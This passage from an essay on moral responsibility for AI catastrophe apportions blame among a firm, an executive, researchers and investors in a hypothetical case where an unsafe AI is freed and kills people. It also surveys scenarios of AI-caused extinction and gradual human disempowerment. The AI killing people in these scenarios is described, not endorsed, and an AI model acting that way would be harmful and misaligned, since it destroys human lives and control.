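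The *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows why someone might want to blame the organisation too. In 1987 the ferry left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. An official inquiry found a "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company. But the manslaughter case against the company collapsed, because the law then required prosecutors to prove that a senior individual was guilty. Parliament changed the law in 2007. Pettit argued that if we can't blame organisations, people will have an incentive to set them up so that nobody is to blame for the harm the organisations do.

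Blaming the firm doesn't clear the managers, though. Each of the three could see that, under the voting rule, the firm was about to free an AI that they themselves thought unsafe, and any of them could have objected. As with Omar and Stringer, the firm's share of the blame doesn't reduce the managers'.

### Four people

Suppose that in the running case an executive approved the training, had the restraints lifted, and decided to ignore the warning signs. She knew about the 10% estimate, and at each stage the project would have stopped without her approval. She is almost as responsible as the firm. Having thousands of people under her doesn't reduce her responsibility, just as having many soldiers under him doesn't reduce a general's.

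A capabilities researcher, whose job was to make the AI more powerful, found a trick that finished training one day earlier. He left before anyone lifted a restraint, so he had no part in the later decisions. On the figures we used for waiting, a year of safety work would save a net 28 million lives in expectation. If the firm would otherwise have spent that day on safety, his trick caused a net 77,000 or so deaths in expectation. It did no harm if the firm would have wasted the day, and very little if a colleague was about to find the same trick. But he didn't know which of these was true when he shared it, and on Kutz's view he is accountable for the gamble, like everyone else who knowingly worked on the project.

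The safety researcher seems the best of the four because she worked to make the AI less dangerous, but her team may have increased the overall risk if the board went ahead only because it had a safety team to point to. Suppose the team reduced the risk from 12% to 10%. If the firm would have trained the AI anyway, she saved 164 million lives in expectation. But if there was a one-in-four chance that the board would have cancelled the project without the team, the risk without it would have been 9%, lower than the 10% with it. The team increased the risk if the chance of cancellation was more than one in six. She is in a better position if she told the board plainly that 10% was still far too high, because the board could then hardly have relied on her for reassurance.

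The investor bought shares for $8,100. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion when it went public. If the firm in the running case raised the same amount, the investor supplied a ten-millionth of it, and someone else would almost certainly have bought the shares. He had no say in any of the three decisions. He bears some responsibility if he read about the 10% risk in the prospectus and hoped to profit from the gamble, but much less than a venture capitalist who sat on the board and pressed the executive to hurry. Someone who later buys the shares from another investor gives the firm no new money, though demand for the shares may help it raise more.

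### Are they bad people?

In an online debate in 2025, one critic of the AI industry argued that people worried about extinction should shun the executives, researchers and investors who drive it, and should call them evil. Tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, whereas a superintelligence could kill 8 billion. The critic said that we judge people and not just trends, and that nobody will believe children are in danger if we stay friendly with those who endanger them. The critic also condemned staff whose safety work serves mainly as publicity, though they could later redeem themselves by leaving and speaking out.

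Others called the work evil but did not call everyone who does it evil. A person can do something terrible in one job without being someone who would do terrible things anywhere, and calling people evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. An employee who works on capabilities at Anthropic said that most people at AI companies range from the morally ordinary to the deeply principled, and that they don't believe their work has the effects its critics expect. The employee thought the work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but put the chance that it was a horrible mistake at about 25%.

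One reply was that ignorance is not always an excuse, and that someone who worked hard for a company that turned out to be a fraud should help the people it cheated, even if they knew nothing about the fraud. The employee accepted that it might be fair to accuse many AI staff of negligence or of avoiding the arguments, but thought most people would fail in the same way. Someone answered that most people don't take jobs with so much power over everyone else.

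Much of this disagreement goes away if we separate permissibility, blame and character. The critic may be right that working on the AI is wrong, even if the employee is also right that most people who do it are no worse than other people. The 25% figure isn't enough to settle whether the employee's own work is permissible, because the size of the mistake matters as well as its probability. If there is a 75% chance that the work reduces the risk by one percentage point and a 25% chance that it increases it by four, the work increases the risk on average.

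There is a better case for shunning people to change what they do, but the debate offered little evidence for it. One participant who worked on alignment at OpenAI and took the danger seriously said that comparisons with Nazis only made them less willing to talk to critics. Jacob Coxon, by contrast, resigned. Fortune (2026) reported his view that Anthropic and OpenAI care more about beating each other and foreign competitors than about safety. Leaving doesn't undo three years of training models, but speaking publicly about what he saw is the kind of repair the critic was asking for.

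### No clear killer

In the running case, there is at least a firm to accuse. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, consider a wider range of ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people, and ask who, if anyone, would be primarily responsible. They first ask whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. They put a case that fits several categories into whichever comes first on the list.

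The developer who hopes that AI will wipe people out would be classed under "individuals", even if her AI also wanted to kill. The running case would be classed under "the AI", because nobody at the firm intended any deaths. This is a sensible way to sort scenarios in order to prevent them, but a poor guide to blame. The firm recklessly created the AI that killed people, and the AI's own intentions don't make the firm less responsible.

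Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended extinction has no such firm. Companies let AI handle their correspondence, then buy robots, which are cheap and pleasant to deal with. Some countries give robots legal rights. By the 2030s robots do nearly all the work and buy most of what the economy produces, and people have few votes and little money. Landowners earn more from solar panels than from crops. The machines kill some violent protesters, but most people starve because hardly anyone still grows food.

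People could also lose control without dying. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can replace people in these roles, economies and governments will have less reason to serve them. A business might replace its accountant with AI, a minister might follow an AI's advice because it is usually better than the civil service's, and a voter might ask an AI whom to support. Each choice may be reasonable, but together they could leave people with no real say in how the world runs.

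Like Parfit's torturers, the users in this story each add very little to a great harm. But the torturers know what they are doing together and gain nothing that could excuse it, whereas the users get real benefits, can't easily see where their choices lead, and have no shared plan. Kutz recognises that his principle fits such cases less well, including pollution by motorists who never agreed to act together.

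Developers have a weaker excuse than their customers because they are better placed to see the whole pattern. They also can't say that their customers' free choices relieve them of responsibility, since Hart and Honoré's rule requires those choices to be informed. Still, a developer whose AI does only what its customers ask is further from killing anyone than the firm in the running case, and is more like a carmaker that knows its cars contribute to climate change.

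A single customer who stops using AI gives up something useful and changes almost nothing. She can more reasonably support rules that would bind everyone, such as a requirement that people keep certain powers of government. A developer that lobbies against such rules does more than sell people a product they want, because it also makes it harder for them to act together.
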